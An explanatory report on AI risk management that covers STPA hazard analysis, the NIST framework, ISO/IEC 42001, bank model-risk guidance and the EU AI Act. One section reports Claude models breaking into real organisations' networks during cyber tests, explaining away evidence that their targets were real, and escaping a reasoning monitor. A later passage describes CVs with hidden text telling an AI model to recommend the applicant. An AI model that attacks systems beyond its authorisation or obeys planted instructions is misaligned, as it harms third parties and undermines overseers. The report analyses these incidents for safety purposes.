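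The team must also decide where the system ends. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will happen. A team that considers only the model might adjust it until its predictions look fair. But if the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and developers may use data from those arrests to train the next version. To find this feedback loop, the team has to treat the police as part of the system.

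Next, the team draws a diagram of the control structure, with the most powerful controllers at the top. Actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. At the bottom of Avola's diagram, a caseworker approves or rejects a claim. City employees higher up manage the tool and request changes from its developer. They report to the aldermen who commissioned the tool, and the aldermen report to the city council. Applicants give feedback through complaints and court cases. If an action in the diagram has no feedback, the team has already found a problem.

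The team then considers how each action could be unsafe. Dobbe, following Leveson, lists four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances | A caseworker follows Avola's advice to reject a claim, but the advice rests on an out-of-date record | An eligible person gets no benefits |
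| Nobody takes an action that safety requires | The city never asks the developer to correct a repeated error | The tool keeps making the error |
| Someone acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The developer updates the rules a month after the law changes | Caseworkers reject people who qualify under the new law |
| Someone continues an action too long or stops it too soon | The city suspends payments during a check and does not resume them afterwards | A family cannot pay its rent |

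De Troya and colleagues identified the out-of-date record and the uncorrected error. The late update and the suspended payments are invented examples.

Finally, the team works out loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. In one scenario, a government database holds old information about an applicant, so Avola applies the law correctly but to the wrong facts. The caseworker trusts Avola because it seems only to carry out the law. Disagreeing with it may also require writing a justification for quality-control staff, which takes time. The caseworker therefore accepts the recommendation, and an eligible applicant gets nothing.

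The city describes the caseworker as the safeguard against such errors, but people who supervise automation often come to rely on the automation. Dobbe cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. In its first statement, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky. American investigators also blamed the car's design, which allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods.

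In later scenarios, the rejected applicant complains to the city, which passes the complaint to her caseworker. The city may never compare her complaint with similar ones, and it keeps no figures on errors. In its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, the city describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. She then goes to the municipal ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the city. The assessment mentions "legal tests" of the software but does not describe them, so the ombudsman cannot judge whether the developer translated the law correctly. A campaign group that wanted to sue would have the same difficulty finding evidence.

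Each scenario should lead to a requirement. For instance, the city could require caseworkers to confirm old records with the applicant before they reject a claim, and sort successful complaints by cause every month.

### What a bias audit would have missed

An auditor could compare how often the city approves claims from different groups. But suppose that out-of-date records cause it to reject 50 of 1,000 eligible applicants in each of two ethnic groups. The impact ratio would be 1, and 100 people would have lost money to which they were entitled. A bias audit could not have produced these findings from the study:

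- Avola can apply the rules correctly and still give wrong advice, because it depends on other government databases.
- Caseworkers may find it easier to accept a wrong recommendation than to overrule it.
- The city has no reliable way to notice repeated errors and have the developer correct them.
- The ombudsman lacks the documents needed to check how the developer turned the law into software.
- People who challenge a decision in court may be unable to get technical evidence.

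De Troya and colleagues had no statistics on decisions, however, so they could not use STPA to determine how often any of these scenarios happens or whether migrants, for example, suffer more than others. A city that wanted to know whom its tool was failing, as well as how it might fail people, would need a bias audit in addition to STPA.

### Trials on AI systems

Eight people took part in the Dutch study: four city employees, two members of the ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Six attended three-hour workshops, where they corrected and extended a draft diagram of the system. City employees filled in the political chain of command, while people from civil society organisations asked who had carried out the risk assessments and what happened to error reports. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One called the method "a completely different way of thinking"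 from the ombudsman's work, which concentrates on the person affected.

The participants helped map the system, but the researchers wrote the rest of the analysis. No caseworkers, software developers or benefit applicants took part. The scenarios are therefore plausible accounts of what could go wrong, and there is no evidence that Avola has led the city to reject anyone wrongly. The researchers also showed that the city's public register of algorithms gave too little information to reveal these problems. For example, it stated that the city had assessed Avola's risks but not what the assessors had found.

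In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on more varied technology. The first case was a Dutch tool that uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to warn doctors of infection in premature babies. They studied it through a meeting with its developers and a published paper. The second was a Canadian project to set insulin doses automatically by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For this case, they met two researchers every month for eight months. The third was image generators that artists use to plan videos, which they studied through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

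Rismani and colleagues found that STPA's main steps worked for all three, with some changes. An analyst can inspect a linear regression but has much more trouble predicting what an image generator will produce. People agree that a crashing aeroplane is unsafe but disagree about which images are harmful, so the list of losses is open to dispute. The researchers reported that STPA helped them find hazards that arise when small problems accumulate, and trace each harm to people who could prevent it. But they were judging their own analyses. A study of this design can show that STPA is feasible for AI, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods or prevents any harm.

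### When the environment and the model both go wrong

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to find secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside partner, was connected to the internet because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend).

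In September, after investigating more closely and discovering a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this explanation. It still believed that nothing would have happened if the environment had been properly isolated. But it had also found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly.

The models responded to the mistake differently. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence, it still took offensive actions, and it stopped only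 when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation of a similar test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

In STPA terms, several protections depended on the assumption that the models were isolated. Anthropic switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure what the models could do, and it relied on isolation to make this safe. It also told the models that they were offline, which made it easier for them to treat real systems as simulated. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. When the isolation failed, the other protections were either missing or made matters worse. Anthropic later found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat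 the environment as simulated.

Anthropic's pre-release tests of the models had not revealed such serious misbehaviour. None had included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. This supports analysing the whole system. But in its July explanation, the company had mostly blamed the environment, which understated the models' role. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which testers had deliberately given it internet access. Better isolation would not have solved that problem, because the access was intended.

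Kroll and colleagues reasonably treat alignment benchmark performance as a property of a component. But the Claude models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run and made the decisions that a human operator would once have made. When a model is also a controller, a system-level analysis has to examine its judgement as carefully as an accident investigator would examine a pilot's. Anthropic is the main source for these findings, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to records and staff for an investigation.

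### Objections about specifications, cost and evidence

STPA was developed for machines whose designers could list every command. An AI agent that controls a computer can take an almost unlimited range of actions, and its developers may not know what a new version can do. Raji and colleagues add that AI developers often do not write down their requirements, and that changing one part of a model's data can affect everything else. An STPA analysis may therefore be out of date after the next update.

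Defenders can reply that the team needs to specify what must never happen, not everything the model might do. An engineer could have written the rule "no strong beam unless the target is in place" without reading AECL's code, and built a lock to enforce it. A rule that test systems must not connect to outside networks likewise works for any model. This reply is good when something outside the model can enforce the rule. It is weaker for a rule against harmful medical advice, because whatever enforces the rule has to understand the advice, and will often be another fallible model.

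STPA also takes more resources than a bias audit, because the team needs documents, time and access to staff. The Dutch city apparently lacked the expertise or resources to complete even its existing assessment in detail. Leveson and Thomas say in their 2018 handbook that when engineers compared STPA with older methods such as FMEA on conventional systems, STPA found more problems at lower cost. But Leveson and Thomas invented STPA, and their comparison is weak evidence of its cost for AI. A small organisation could at least start with a rough analysis of the whole system and study in detail only the parts that could cause serious harm.

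The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. Rismani and colleagues found only a handful of earlier applications of STPA to AI, and there seems to be no study that compares harm from similar AI systems with and without such an analysis. Kroll and colleagues call model-focused audits and documents "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", but so far the same criticism applies to STPA for AI.

Supporters often point to aviation, where Raji and colleagues put the rate at one commercial accident per two million flights. Airlines also have licensed pilots, compulsory accident investigations and regulators who can ground a fleet, so it's hard to know how much hazard analysis contributes to that safety record. Disasters are too rare for a simple trial, but wrongful benefits decisions are common enough to test. A city could introduce an STPA team's recommended changes in half its welfare offices and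 compare the rates of successful appeals with those in the other half.

### The dispute over probability

Safety specialists disagree about Leveson's distrust of probability estimates, but the Therac-25 shows the reason for it. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL estimated a 4-in-a-billion probability that the computer would select the wrong mode. It gave no justification for the number and left programming errors out of the analysis. After an overdose in 1985, AECL modified the machine and claimed that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious burn soon afterwards, the company did not investigate, partly because of that claimed improvement.

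Kroll and colleagues criticise organisations for multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components and then ignoring the tiny result. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a caseworker misses one in ten of a tool's errors and a second reviewer also misses one in ten. If they make their mistakes independently, one error in a hundred gets past both. If both miss errors because they trust the tool, the figure could be nearly one in ten. If the tool makes 5,000 errors a year, 50 wrong decisions would get through in the first case and almost 500 could in the second. Dobbe argues that developers should therefore set firm constraints on the system instead of relying on a low probability of failure.

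But a team with 200 loss scenarios and a limited budget can hardly decide which to tackle first without some view of how likely each one is. The AI Act defines risk partly by probability, so a provider that ignored likelihood would struggle to comply. Nuclear regulators have long used probability estimates alongside fixed design rules. Raji and colleagues draw on Leveson's work but still rank risks by likelihood and severity.

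AECL's figures are a reason to avoid invented numbers more than a reason to avoid numbers altogether. A city can count how often caseworkers overrule a tool and how often appeals succeed, and it should use those figures. Nobody had comparable data on how often a new AI agent would attack a stranger's network, and the same problem complicates attempts to set numerical risk limits for frontier models. Without such data, engineers can still require a mechanical lock or a disconnected network before they agree on the odds of harm.

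## What do voluntary risk-management standards require?

A hazard analysis covers one system at a time, but a large employer may use dozens of AI systems. Standards bodies have published routines that an organisation can apply to all of them. An organisation that adopts such a routine mostly agrees to make certain decisions, run tests and keep records, but it has a lot of freedom over what to decide.

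### NIST's four functions

In 2020 Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the main part of the framework's version 1.0, lists 72 outcomes for organisations to aim for, under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose an employer applies these outcomes while deciding whether to buy the CV-screening tool.

Under *govern*, the employer makes arrangements that cover all its AI systems. It keeps an inventory of the systems, works out which laws apply, trains staff and makes senior executives responsible for decisions about risk. It also plans what to do if a supplier's system fails and how to retire a system safely. For the screening tool, it might put the head of recruitment in charge and keep enough recruiters to read CVs by hand for a week.

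Under *map*, the employer describes the tool's purpose, its users and the setting where they will use it. NIST asks how people will use and oversee the output, so the employer should record that its recruiters rarely read past the fiftieth name. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each benefit and harm, using evidence such as incident reports and the views of people outside the project. By the end it should know enough to make a first "go/no-go" decision, including whether it needs AI for this job at all.

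Under *measure*, the employer chooses tests, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risk it can't measure. For example, it can compare selection rates for men and women, but it can't find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so it should record that gap. NIST wants test conditions to resemble real use and experts who did not build the tool to help with regular assessments. Applicants should also have a way to report problems and appeal, and the employer should use their feedback to improve its measurements.

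Under *manage*, the employer decides whether to go ahead and which risks to deal with first. If the tests show that two-column CVs get unfairly low scores, it could accept the risk, give up the tool, insure itself against claims or make the supplier fix the fault. NIST lists all four kinds of response. If the employer goes ahead, it needs a way to switch the tool off and a procedure for telling affected people about errors.

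Most organisations would begin with *govern* and then *map*, but NIST lets them work in any order and expects them to repeat the functions as the tool and its uses change.

### What NIST leaves to the employer

The largest gap is that the framework sets no limit on how much risk the employer may accept. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The outcome on bias requires only that the employer evaluate it and document the results, so an employer that finds and documents an impact ratio of 0.5 has achieved that outcome. Another outcome requires the remaining safety risk to stay within the employer's tolerance, which the employer sets itself.

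NIST says organisations should stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. It leaves the employer to judge whether wrongly rejecting two hundred people a year is severe harm.

The employer also chooses the measurements and may use only some of the 72 outcomes, which NIST says are not a checklist. Two employers could therefore both claim to follow the framework even if one has tested its tool thoroughly and the other has only written a policy and an inventory. An outsider would need to see their records to tell the difference.

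A smaller gap affects applicants directly. NIST asks organisations to document the residual risk to those who acquire a system and to its end users, which for the screening tool means the employer and its recruiters. Rejected applicants belong to neither group, although NIST acknowledges elsewhere that residual risk also falls on "affected individuals and communities".

There are good reasons for leaving so much open. A single numerical limit would have been arbitrary in 2023, because the same framework has to suit a film recommendation system and an insulin pump, and NIST admits that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk. NIST also accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be usable in some settings, because nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable there.

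NIST adds detail through "profiles", which adapt the framework to a technology or sector. It published a generative AI profile in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Legislators can also give the framework legal weight, as Colorado briefly did when it let companies cite it as evidence of reasonable care.

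The framework is now changing for political reasons as well as technical ones. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 includes outcomes on diverse teams and on the environmental impact of training models, so both are likely to be removed. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions but renames the framework the SI Risk Management Framework, after "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

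### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter than NIST's framework because a company must meet its requirements to be certified. The software company that makes the screening tool would first choose the scope of its management system, meaning the products and departments it will cover. Its managers would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company would then assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and compare its measures with the 38 controls in an annex. It can leave out a control if it explains why. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds.

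Much of the standard overlaps with NIST's framework, so a company that has thoroughly implemented one has done much of the work for the other. NIST has matched its framework's outcomes to the clauses of the standard's final draft. For example, the outcome on periodic review corresponds to the clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment.

The certifier's auditor interviews staff and examines a sample of records. Suppose she finds a complaint that the screening tool misreads two-column CVs. If the company logged the complaint, assessed the risk and decided under its own criteria that the fault was tolerable, it may have met the standard. She does not have to test the tool on any CVs, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. The certificate is evidence that the company has a working procedure for handling faults, but the tool may still have serious ones. If the company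 limited the scope of certification to its chatbot, the certificate doesn't cover the screening tool.

A company can have a certified quality system and still sell defective products, as a scandal over breast implants showed. For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The company hid the silicone before the auditors' announced visits. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers had no general duty to test products or visit unannounced, but had to act if they saw signs of a problem. EU medical device law now requires surprise audits.

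That was deliberate fraud, and most companies that seek a certificate are presumably honest. Checking procedures also has an advantage for AI, because a laboratory's test of the screening tool may be out of date after the next update, whereas a company with a good procedure will test every update. A buyer would ideally want both a certificate for the company and recent test results for the tool.

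### Guidance on risks, impacts and values

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts the general risk guidance of ISO 31000 to AI. It adds lists of common sources of risk in AI systems, such as poor training data and the degree of automation. A team working on the screening tool might use such a list to ask whether the recruiter makes the decision or only approves the tool's. The document contains recommendations rather than requirements, so nobody can certify a company against it. It will probably need updating once the new edition of ISO 31000 is out.

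ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessment, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires but describes only briefly. The team records what the system is for, how people might misuse it, what data it uses and where it will operate. It then lists everyone the system could affect and the likely benefits and harms for each group. Applicants belong on that list even though they neither buy nor operate the screening tool.

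Under IEEE 7000, published in 2021, the team first describes how people will use the product, then asks users and others affected which values are at stake. The questions come from several ethical theories and include what good or harm the product could do, what duties its makers have, and how it might affect people's character. The team then ranks the values and turns the important ones into requirements that engineers can implement and test.

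Suppose applicants say they want a fair chance to be considered. The team might turn this into the requirement that a CV's layout must not affect its score. The engineers could then specify that one-column and two-column versions of the same CV must score within two points of each other out of 100. Mittelstadt found this kind of translation missing in 2019. But the result depends on whom the team consults. If it had consulted only recruiters, speed might have been the most important value.

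### The employer's risk and the applicant's risk

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has a more basic objection to the international standards. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* argues that they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act protects individuals. It also finds that they focus on the organisation, although the Act needs standards about the product.

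The difference can reverse the order in which a company deals with its risks. Suppose an employer identifies two problems that the screening tool could have next year and estimates the following figures.

| Problem | Chance | Cost to the employer if it happens | Expected cost to the employer | Effect on applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool goes offline for two days in the busiest month | 1 in 2 | €40,000 in overtime | €20,000 | Everyone waits two days longer |
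| An update marks down people who took time off to care for relatives | 1 in 2 | €10,000 in handling complaints | €5,000 | About 300 qualified people lose their chance of an interview |

An employer that ranks risks by their cost to itself will deal with the outage first. Someone who ranks them by harm to applicants will start with the faulty update, because the two are equally likely and losing an interview harms an applicant far more than a short delay.

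The law can bring the two rankings closer together by making harm to applicants expensive for the employer. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a regulator would discover the faulty update and fine the employer €500,000, the expected cost of the update would rise from €5,000 to €30,000, and the employer would also rank it first. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected cost would be €7,500, and the employer would still rank the outage first. New York's experience with bias audits suggests that the lower chance may often be more realistic.

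The JRC's objection is strongest against ISO/IEC 23894, which takes its idea of risk from ISO 31000. It is weaker against the other documents because NIST explicitly counts harm to individuals and communities, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of effects on people, and ISO/IEC 42005 is entirely about such effects. A careful employer using any of these three would at least record the 300 lost interviews.

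Even then, the employer decides how many lost interviews are acceptable. NIST defines risk tolerance in terms of the organisation's own objectives, and a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own risk criteria. Applicants bear the risk without any say in the limit. This seems to be the part of the JRC's objection that still holds, and listing more harms would not answer it.

The JRC also wants standards that are precise enough to verify. A provider should have to show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that its protective measures work. Documents that contain only guidance can't give companies a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, which rules out ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005 as they stand. European committees have therefore been writing their own standards, including EN 18286 on quality management and the draft prEN 18228 on risk management. The JRC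 doesn't reject all of the international work, and thought that an ISO/IEC document on transparency, for instance, could be a solid foundation.

### Model risk management in banks

Banks had a version of these routines long before NIST wrote its framework. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how to price investments and how much capital to hold, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. In April 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued SR 11-7, their guidance on this problem.

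The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes two main sources of model risk. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a bank might apply a model built on data from prosperous borrowers to a new market where incomes are less stable. The guidance also warns that models that share data or assumptions may fail together.

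Their main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. It requires reviewers who have an incentive to find faults, so they should be separate from the developers and their pay should not depend on approving models. Reviewers also need the technical competence to find faults and enough influence to make the bank act on what they find.

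In independent validation, reviewers who neither built the model nor use it examine its theory and data, check that it still works as conditions change, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2 per cent of a group of borrowers would default and 4 per cent did, the reviewers must find out why.

The supervisors did not expect the model's users to do this job. People seldom question a result that benefits them, and they may think a model is safe simply because its decisions have turned out well for the bank. A recruiter who fills every post quickly may likewise fail to question a hiring model. Even independent reviewers cannot fully check a lending model's refusals, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans.

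JPMorgan's validation process failed in January 2012, when its reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio. A spreadsheet the model used divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look less volatile. The measured risk fell by about half, and the traders later lost roughly $6 billion. The bank's inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the trading side. The bank had independent reviewers, as the guidance recommended, but they lacked either the competence to find the error or the influence to insist on more time.

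On 17 April 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It retains effective challenge and validation but is looser in several ways. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full text, states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", which gives banks more freedom over where they place reviewers.

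A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. The supervisors excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers other kinds of AI, and the supervisors expect each bank to use its existing risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need.

Suppose a bank uses the screening tool to hire staff. The guidance probably covers the tool while it is an ordinary statistical model that scores CVs. If the supplier replaces that model with a large language model that reads the same CVs and gives the same kind of score, the guidance no longer covers the tool, even though its errors may be harder to predict. The exclusion changes less than it appears to for a chatbot that only writes text, because the 2011 guidance covered only models with quantitative output. The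 gap may be temporary. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin announced that the supervisors planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The JRC's complaint also clearly applies to bank guidance. In 2011 the supervisors defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", such as financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. The 2026 definition mentions only "adverse financial consequences". A model that turns away thousands of reliable borrowers may cost a bank little, so it would not rank as a high risk under either definition. Those borrowers have to rely on separate laws against discrimination in lending.

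### Adoption and results

It is hard to know how many organisations use these documents. Organisations don't have to register their use of NIST's framework, and the agency publishes only examples that organisations choose to share. Use of ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to trace because companies often announce their certificates, as Amazon's cloud business did in November 2024 and Anthropic did in January 2025. These announcements show that some large developers find a certificate worth having, but readers can't tell from them what share of companies has one or how much each company changed to get it.

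There is even less evidence about results. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left evaluation of the framework to future work and encouraged users to judge for themselves whether it had helped. Comparing incident rates would require a list of adopters and reliable incident counts for both adopters and other organisations. The United States has no general system for sharing such information. In November 2026, after a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

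Single cases can't settle the question. Anthropic announced its certificate about eighteen months before it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. A certified company can still have serious incidents, but nobody knows how many Anthropic would have had without the management system.

Evidence from workplace safety is more encouraging. In a 2024 study, Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel estimated that certification under OHSAS 18001, a management system standard for health and safety, reduced injuries and illnesses at American workplaces by about a fifth. Their estimate accounts for the fact that certified workplaces already had fewer injuries before certification, which would have exaggerated the effect in a simple comparison.

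The result may not carry over to AI, because a management system can correct only recorded faults. An injured worker knows that she is hurt, and American law requires many employers to record such injuries, so managers can see whether their procedures work. An applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects usually doesn't know it, and neither does the employer.

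## How does the EU AI Act turn principles into engineering requirements?

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires much of the work that is voluntary under NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* notes that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. To write them, the EU reused a method it had developed for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

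### A law modelled on product safety

Until the 1980s, European legislators tried to put the technical details of products into law. Governments had to agree unanimously, so rules for a single product could take years and might be out of date when they arrived. In 1985 the legislators decided that they would set "essential requirements", the results that a product must achieve, and standards bodies would work out how to achieve and test them. The EU updated this system in 2008 and called it the New Legislative Framework. The AI Act regulates AI through the same system, as explained in the October 2025 draft of a quality standard for AI from CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC.

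Toys show how the system works. EU law requires that toys for children under three, and any parts that come off, be too big to swallow or inhale. The European standard EN 71 turns this into a test with a metal cylinder about 32 millimetres wide. If a part fits entirely inside the cylinder, the toy fails. The manufacturer runs the test, keeps the results, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the toy. The mark indicates that the product conforms to EU requirements and has been through the required checks, according to a 1993 EU decision, but it doesn't mean that an official has examined the toy.

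The AI Act has all of these elements: essential requirements, standards, a conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements), a declaration and a CE mark. But for a hiring tool, nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent of the cylinder.

### Which systems are high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements. For some others, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The Act places almost no new duties on most software, such as spam filters. General-purpose models have a separate set of rules.

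A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside check, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its purpose may fall within one of eight areas listed in an annex, including education, credit, policing and employment. The annex includes systems that analyse and filter job applications, so it covers the CV-screening tool.

The annex exempts systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs to a common format might qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating them from their personal data, so the screening tool cannot qualify.

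A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The register should help outsiders find wrongly claimed exemptions of the kind that stay hidden in New York, but only if providers are honest enough to register. The 2026 amendments to the Act shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

The Act gave the European Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines on this boundary, but the Commission had released only a draft by June, when the law firm Arthur Cox described the draft in *EU AI Act* (2026).

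### The duties of the screening tool's provider

The table shows the main requirements for the tool itself. The last column lists questions that the Act leaves open, many of which ethics principles also left open.

| Requirement | What the software company must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find, reduce and keep reviewing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | How much risk may remain |
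| Data governance (Article 10) | Record where the hiring data came from and check them for bias and gaps | How representative the data must be |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Keep a file on the tool's design, data and tests for ten years after sale | Relatively little, because an annex lists the contents |
| Logging (Article 12) | Make the tool automatically record events, such as which version scored a CV | Exactly which events to record |
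| Information for users (Article 13) | Tell the employer how accurate the tool is, where it is weak and how to oversee it | How much detail is enough |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a recruiter understand, overrule and stop the tool | Whether reading fifty CVs out of thousands counts as oversight |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of each and declare the tool's accuracy | The minimum accuracy |

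Under Article 9, the company must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It should expect some recruiters to stop at the fiftieth name, even if its manual tells them not to. Its duty covers only risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If a recruiter interviews mostly men from a balanced shortlist, that is largely a matter for the employer and discrimination law.

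The company must judge that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the tool as a whole, is acceptable. Suppose it accepts any fault that wrongly rejects fewer than 1 per cent of qualified applicants. The tool misreads two-column CVs, undervalues foreign degrees and marks down career breaks, and each fault wrongly rejects 0.8 per cent. Each is acceptable on its own, but if they affect different people, the tool wrongly rejects 2.4 per cent of qualified applicants. The company must also decide whether that total is acceptable. People disagree about whether anyone should treat a violation of rights as an acceptable risk at all.

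The company must also test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance, according to the text of Article 9 reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. If it has set a minimum impact ratio of 0.9 for women and the test gives 0.83, it can't then lower the minimum to 0.8 so that the tool passes, though it could have chosen 0.8 at the start. The same article requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

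A company may need sensitive data to find bias, a data governance problem that troubled the drafters of ethics principles. EU law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity, health and religion, so a provider may be unable to check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. Under a new Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments (on EUR-Lex), the provider of a high-risk system may exceptionally use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. The provider must secure the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Employers that use high-risk systems, and developers of other AI systems, may now do the same if it is strictly necessary, but Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. New York's auditors often lacked data on race and were not allowed to estimate it, so a legal way to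 obtain such data is an improvement.

The duty on robustness and cybersecurity covers attempts to manipulate the tool. Some job seekers hide white text on a white background in their CVs, listing every skill in the advertisement or telling an AI model to recommend them. The recruiter can't see the text, but the software reads it. The provider has to take suitable measures against such inputs, perhaps by removing invisible text before the tool scores the CV.

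### Duties on the company and after the sale

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for building and maintaining AI systems. The procedures must cover 13 subjects, including design control, testing, data management, risk management and who in the company is responsible for what. A small company's procedures can be less elaborate, but they must provide the same level of protection.

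After the sale, the company must collect data on how the tool performs and look for new risks. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If an update caused the tool to discriminate unlawfully against women, the company would have to report the discrimination. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring, including a template, by September 2027. Under the original Act, the template would have been binding, but the 2026 amendments made it voluntary.

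### Self-assessment and the CE mark

The provider can assess the screening tool's conformity without an outside body's approval. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical file shows the tool meets its requirements, and that it has developed the tool as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds a CE mark (in digital form for software) and registers the tool in the EU database. If it makes a substantial modification, it has to repeat the assessment.

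The same applies to nearly all the high-risk uses in the annex. The main exception is biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. Their providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they generally need a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, so the body that checks a medical device also checks the AI inside it. The 2026 amendments removed machinery from this arrangement, and the Commission will write matching requirements into machinery law instead.

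Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and for toys it has been normal for decades. It is less reassuring for the screening tool, because an applicant can't examine the software that scored her, whereas anyone can repeat the cylinder test on a toy from a shop. The Act therefore depends heavily on the authorities, who can demand the technical file and order a company to fix or withdraw its tool. A provider that neglects its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller companies the lower figure is the limit. Such fines could deter companies far more than New York's $500 penalties, but only if the authorities inspect tools instead of waiting for complaints.

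### The presumption of conformity

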